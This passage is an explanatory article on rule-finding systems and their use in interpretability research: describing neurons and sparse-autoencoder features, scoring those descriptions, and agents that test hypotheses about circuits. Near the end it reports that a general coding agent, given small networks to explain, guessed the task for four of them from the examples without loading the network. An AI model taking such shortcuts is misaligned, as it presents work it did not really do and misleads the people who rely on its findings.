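Giving the models the true rules instead of general advice raised Claude Opus 5's score by 34.1 points. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. With the rules, Claude Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs, while Qwen3.8-27B did so in only 6 of 40, the same number as with general advice. So Claude Opus 5's main difficulty was finding the rules, while Qwen3.8-27B struggled even when it had them.

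Applying a rule is harder here than in Odeen because the player must plan a valid path, not just label one. The models also ran without extended reasoning. Supplying the true rules still works as a test for any version of the procedure. If the score rises sharply, the generator needs improvement or the system needs more informative examples. If the score hardly changes, generating more rules is unlikely to help.

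A program can sometimes make up for a model's weakness in applying rules. On a separate set of games, software that let the models write and run code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 6.4 to 26.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 30.6 to 68.1. Some of the gain came from submitting several paths at once and using the game to find the valid one. Without the levels where code submitted three or more paths in one turn, the scores were 23.5 and 55.3. The software also differed in other ways, so code may not account for all of the improvement.

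### A short build list

1. Prompt for varied rules. Take many separate samples and ask for different kinds of rule, such as rules about number, colour and position. Hypothesis Search drew 64 samples per puzzle and still found a correct rule only about half the time. Remove duplicates before checking.

2. Fix the checker before looking at the results, and test it on rules with known labels. Someone who adjusts the checker after seeing which rules pass may end up tuning it to accept a favourite. If the model revises a program after it fails, count the revision as another candidate, because it gets another chance to pass by luck.

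3. Log every rejected rule, together with the examples it missed. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated rules, keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the ideas they have ruled out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), one of the two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning between steps. A log can also expose bad data: if many otherwise good rules miss the same example, its label may be wrong.

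4. Keep "unknown" as an allowed output, and set the threshold for answering in advance, according to what a wrong answer costs. In the string-editing test by Wang and colleagues, three of the five tasks that GPT-4 failed to solve had mistakes in their examples, and a system that always returns its best fit would have given no sign of this.

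## What the returned rule explains, and using the method on the parts of a neural network

A returned rule explains the data if it correctly describes which examples get which label. It explains the system's predictions if the system labels new examples as it does because of that rule. A rule can do either without the other. In the game about touching pyramids, the CRN's rule was wrong about the data, but it was the reason for the CRN's labels. In another game, the conscious empiricist returned the true rule but mislabelled some rows, so the rule explained the data but not the system's labels.

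Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real reason for a system's output.

### Editing the rule

In a CRN, the checker computes each new label from the example and the stated rule, so changing the rule can change the label. Norelli and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose system denies a loan. The rule it returns is that the applicant has two unpaid loans and lives in a district where many people are insolvent. The bank can delete the condition about the district and compute a new prediction from the unpaid loans alone.

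The effect of this edit is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose the rule is the complete condition for denying a loan.

| Two unpaid loans? | High-insolvency district? | Original rule | District condition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Denied | Denied |
| Yes | No | Approved | Denied |
| No | Yes | Approved | Approved |
| No | No | Approved | Approved |

The applicant in the example is in the top row, so the answer is still "denied" after the edit. The edit changes the answer only for people with two unpaid loans who live elsewhere, who are now denied. To test whether the address mattered for this applicant, the bank should keep the original rule and change the address. The rule would then approve the loan, so the address did matter.

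The bank should also recompute the hit rate after editing the rule. If its records include people in better districts who had two unpaid loans and still repaid the new one, the shorter rule misclassifies them. The bank may still prefer the shorter rule, but it will know how much accuracy it loses.

The rule explains the label, but not why the system chose that rule. The choice depends on the known examples, the candidates the generator wrote, and how the system breaks ties. Another run might return a rule that fits the records equally well but denies loans to different people.

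Editing an explanation written after the fact doesn't change the prediction it explains. Norelli and colleagues describe systems in which one component makes a prediction and another then writes a reason for it, with no causal link between the two. Such an explanation can still be accurate. pacX even limits how often its formula may disagree with the model it describes, but rewriting the formula wouldn't change the model's decisions.

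A builder can test whether the checker's labels depend on the rule it is given by trying two rules that disagree on a row. For a row with two red pyramids, the checker should answer "no" under "exactly 1 red pyramid" and "yes" under "at least 1 red pyramid". Rows on which the rules agree are weak evidence, since even the radical empiricist labelled most rows correctly without any rule. The test is especially important when the checker is a general-purpose language model, which might label examples mostly from prior knowledge of the subject instead of the rule.

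### The checker's reading of the rule

A CRN returns a readable rule, but the networks that generate and check it are still opaque, and the labels depend on how the checker interprets the rule. The CRN won 77.7% of games but stated a correct rule in only 73.7%. So in about one in twenty of its wins, a person applying the rule as written would have got different labels or been unable to apply it.

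In Odeen this flexibility helped, because it mostly made ungrammatical sentences usable. It would be less welcome at a bank, where a customer told that the reason for a decision was "two unpaid loans" needs to know whether a late payment counts as unpaid. The answer is encoded in the checker's weights. One way to find out is to have people apply the rule to a few dozen examples, including borderline ones, and compare their labels with the checker's.

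### Does leaving out a word prevent bias?

Norelli and colleagues argue, but don't show experimentally, that a builder can keep a CRN from using an undesirable pattern, such as one based on skin colour, by choosing a language that can't express it. If no training rule in Odeen contained "pointing up" or "pointing down", they write, the checker would treat all pyramids alike, even if 90% of them pointed up. They suggest that avoiding discrimination requires a well-designed language rather than a balanced dataset.

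Their own loan rule is a good reason for doubt. It has no term for race or religion, but it includes "district", which is often related to both. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another live in high-insolvency districts, and that 10% of each group have two unpaid loans, wherever they live. The rule then denies loans to 8% of the first group and 2% of the second. Without the district condition, it would deny loans to 10% of each group.

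The builder could also remove "district" from the language, but an employer, a school or a shopping habit can be a proxy for the same trait. Removing each word also increases the number of real patterns that the system can't express.

Bias can also enter through the checker, which receives the whole example, not just the parts the rule mentions. In Odeen, the labels follow the rules exactly, so using the other parts would not help the checker in training. But if a bank's staff interpreted "poor repayment record" more harshly for one group, a checker trained on their past decisions could learn to do the same, even though the stated rule would be the same for everyone.

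A stated rule makes some problems easier to spot, since anyone can see the word "district" in it and ask why it is there. To find the other problems, the bank has to compare the system's decisions across groups, as it would with any other model.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

Researchers have also used the procedure to study opaque networks, one part at a time. For each token of a text (a word or a piece of one), a neuron in a language model produces a number called its activation. The known examples are pieces of text, labeled with the neuron's activations. One language model, the generator, proposes a description of what the neuron responds to, such as "days of the week". Another, the checker, uses the description to predict the activations.

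A description found this way can only explain the data, which here means the neuron's behaviour. Editing it has no effect on the neuron.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model:

1. GPT-4 reads a few excerpts on which the neuron responds strongly, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description.
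2. GPT-4 then reads other text together with the description, but without the activations, and predicts the activation of each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

If aᵢ is the true activation of token i, pᵢ the predicted one, and ā and p̄ their averages, the correlation is

Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²).

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction does not change it. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for neurons with several meanings, still uses this score, computed on text kept back for testing.

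*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how the score can mislead. A neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The activations below are invented.

| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| "2000" | 10 | 10 |
| "2000", in another sentence | 8 | 10 |
| "pizza" | 0 | 0 |
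| "the" | 0 | 0 |
| "Tuesday" | 0 | 0 |
| "2001" | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.99 over the first five tokens, and adding "2001" lowers it to 0.70. But the test text may well not contain "2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%.

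Even by this lenient measure, most descriptions scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average score of 0.15. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did the work, counted more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

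### Detection and fuzzing

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so later work describes features instead. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treats a feature's description as a yes-or-no rule, which makes the task more like Odeen. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and five short texts, then marks each text 1 if the feature should be active somewhere in it and 0 if not. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Both scores are the share of correct answers.

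The main test uses 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. For example, if the model recognises 60 of the activating texts and rejects 88 of the others, the detection score is 148/200, or 0.74. The median scores were as follows.

| What the description was for | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| A random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
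| The 32 most active neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features, Gemma 2 9B (131,000 in total) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features, Llama 3.1 8B (262,000 in total) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Features are clearly easier to describe than neurons. But a description that scores 0.74 can still be wrong about most of the texts it picks out, because most features are active in fewer than one text in a thousand. Suppose 1,000 texts in a million activate the feature, and the error rates are the same as in the example. The description then picks out 600 of those 1,000 texts and about 120,000 others, so only about one in 200 of the texts it picks out activates the feature.

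The two scores can also differ for the same description. Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature active on words like "is", described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the highlighted words were of the right type, but only 0.43 on detection, because it was too vague about which sentences they appeared in. Comparing the two scores therefore gives some idea of what is wrong with a description.

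### Descriptions that score well and fail stricter tests

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on new sentences. Half of these sentences contained things the description covered, and the others contained things that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of what its description covered, and the description covered 50% of what the neuron responded to. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, a higher GPT-4 score did not predict a better result.

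Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their descriptions generally had about as much effect as doing so for neurons chosen at random, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

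This test serves the same purpose for a neuron as editing the rule does for a CRN, and most of the descriptions failed it. They may still be useful for describing when a neuron responds, but they are a poor guide to which neurons to change.

Part of the difficulty is that the wording is vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues would prefer descriptions written in something like a programming language, which has a fixed meaning. A hand-written checker could also test such descriptions.

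Paulo and colleagues responded to the problem with a score for what a feature does to the model's output. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the description becomes to another model that reads the result:

average of log p(description | altered text) − average of log p(description | normal text).

One feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the input explains when it is active, and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have higher output scores, so some features that seem impossible to describe may only need to be described by their effects on the output.

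Conversely, features with different descriptions can do nearly the same thing. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". Adding either feature's contribution at positions where both were inactive raised the score of the same next word, "aim", in at least 15 of 18 prompts. Someone who read only descriptions of the features' inputs would think they had little in common.

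### What is harder here than in Odeen

In Odeen, a short sentence determines every label, and the known examples rule out every other meaning. Network parts come with neither guarantee.

The parts of a neural network also respond with varying strength, so a description may identify the right texts but wrongly predict which ones produce the strongest response. Zhang and Wang tested this by writing descriptions for 80 artificial features, then a second version of each with the strong and middling responses swapped. Yes-or-no scoring gave the correct version a higher score for at most 22 of the 80. Their own method, in which a model ranks a weak, a middling and a strong example, scored the correct version higher for all 80.

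A part with several unrelated meanings needs a rule joined by "or", and a test can easily miss one of the meanings. In an example from Zhang and Wang, a feature responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 200 tokens has a 98% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a description that covered only Socrates would get a perfect score, as would any other description that predicted no response. Balanced samples help only if they include both meanings.

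A description based only on a feature's strongest activations can miss other inputs that activate it. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, a model used a feature's strongest examples to describe it as responding to buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, random examples led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest examples led to one that scored 0.89. A system can generate candidates from both kinds of sample and test them all on the whole range.

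The most important parts of a network may be harder to describe than the rest. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and sorted the features by their share of the total activation. A model given only a feature's description ranked three examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give about 17%. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders.

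Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the scores are also unreliable for individual features. They changed one step of the scoring process at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that all the variation came from these differences, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives the results for the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

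| What changed | Simulated activations | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| The model writing the descriptions | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Average scores over many features were fairly stable, so the medians reported by Paulo and colleagues can still support a general comparison of features and neurons. But on detection and simulated activations, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how good a description is. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting any difference.

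### Agents that explain circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour in a network. Explaining one means finding out what each component does, and this usually takes experiments as well as examples. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE to do this. For each component, it works in a loop:

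1. Observe. The agent writes and runs code to record what the component does on various inputs.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes a role for the component in words.
3. Test. It designs an experiment that changes the component's activity, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. The instructions tell it to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.
4. If the hypothesis fails, the agent adds it to the prompt and proposes another, up to three in total.

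One small network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent observed that one component's output for "x" was very different from its output for any other letter, and proposed that the component detects "x". It then swapped the component's outputs for an "x" and another letter, and the network behaved almost exactly as if the letters themselves had been swapped.

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small networks built from known programs, so they knew the role of each of the 163 components. The agent had to assign each component one of five general roles, describe what it does, and work out the task of the whole network. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted.

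| Model running the agent | General role correct | Description quality (0 to 1) | Whole task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so the scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best model scored only 59% of the available credit on them.

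The main difficulty was testing hypotheses, not generating them. In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses of the three stronger models almost always followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code reliably, but its experiments were more often incomplete.

An incomplete experiment can fail to distinguish two descriptions of a component, just as a set of examples can fail to distinguish two rules. In the network that tracks "x", one component averages a signal over all earlier letters. The agent described it as attending mainly to the "x" letters. The planned test was to disable the component and see whether the fraction came out wrong. It would come out wrong under either description, so the test couldn't show which was correct.

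When the testing stage was removed, the share of whole tasks solved fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen-3-Coder. So testing helped most with the models that could both design and run an experiment. Agents may not test their ideas unless the procedure requires it. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, it changed a component's activity for only 15 of them. For four, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

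Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way, uses or appears to use when it adds three numbers. One hypothesis was that one component carries the third number to the end of the prompt. Disabling that component made no difference, which refuted the hypothesis. The agent then proposed that the component is a backup, and found that disabling it did make a difference once two other components were also disabled.

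Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying whole tasks in the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. Its mistakes often came from treating a signal that accompanied the answer as a cause of it. These results cover only one circuit, but they suggest that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

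### When to report that no description fits

Tools for describing network parts rarely have an equivalent of "unknown". Paulo and colleagues' prompt requires a description at the end of every reply, and a part without a good one gets a low score. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a "tentative" explanation, even if an experiment has refuted it. Both systems therefore follow something like the best-score policy.

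Under a strict policy, very few neurons would get a description. If Bills and colleagues had required a score of at least 0.8, they would have reported "no adequate description" for more than 99% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and many of the remaining descriptions would have failed the stricter tests by Huang and colleagues.

But a method may fail to find a description that exists. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process images as well as text. Such a model turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, and the paper tested whether those numbers correspond to words that fit the patch. Two older methods found suitable words for 24% and 32% of patches, according to a language model acting as judge. LatentLens, which compares each patch with words in the context of whole captions, found them for 68%. So at least 58% of the patches that the weaker older method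 could not describe had a suitable description.

A result of "no adequate description" applies only to the search that was run, so the report should state what that search covered. The result is justified when, over several draws of fresh examples from the component's whole range of responses, the best candidate does little better than a random description. Before settling on this result, the system should try candidates based on different samples, descriptions with more than one part, and descriptions of the component's effect on the output.

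Often the most accurate report falls between a rule that fits and "unknown". A description may fit the strongest responses well and the weaker ones badly, or predict when a component responds but not what it does. The system can then return the description with its score for each range of responses and the results of any experiments, including those that failed. That may be enough for someone browsing for interesting features, but anyone who plans to change the model needs a description that has passed an experiment.
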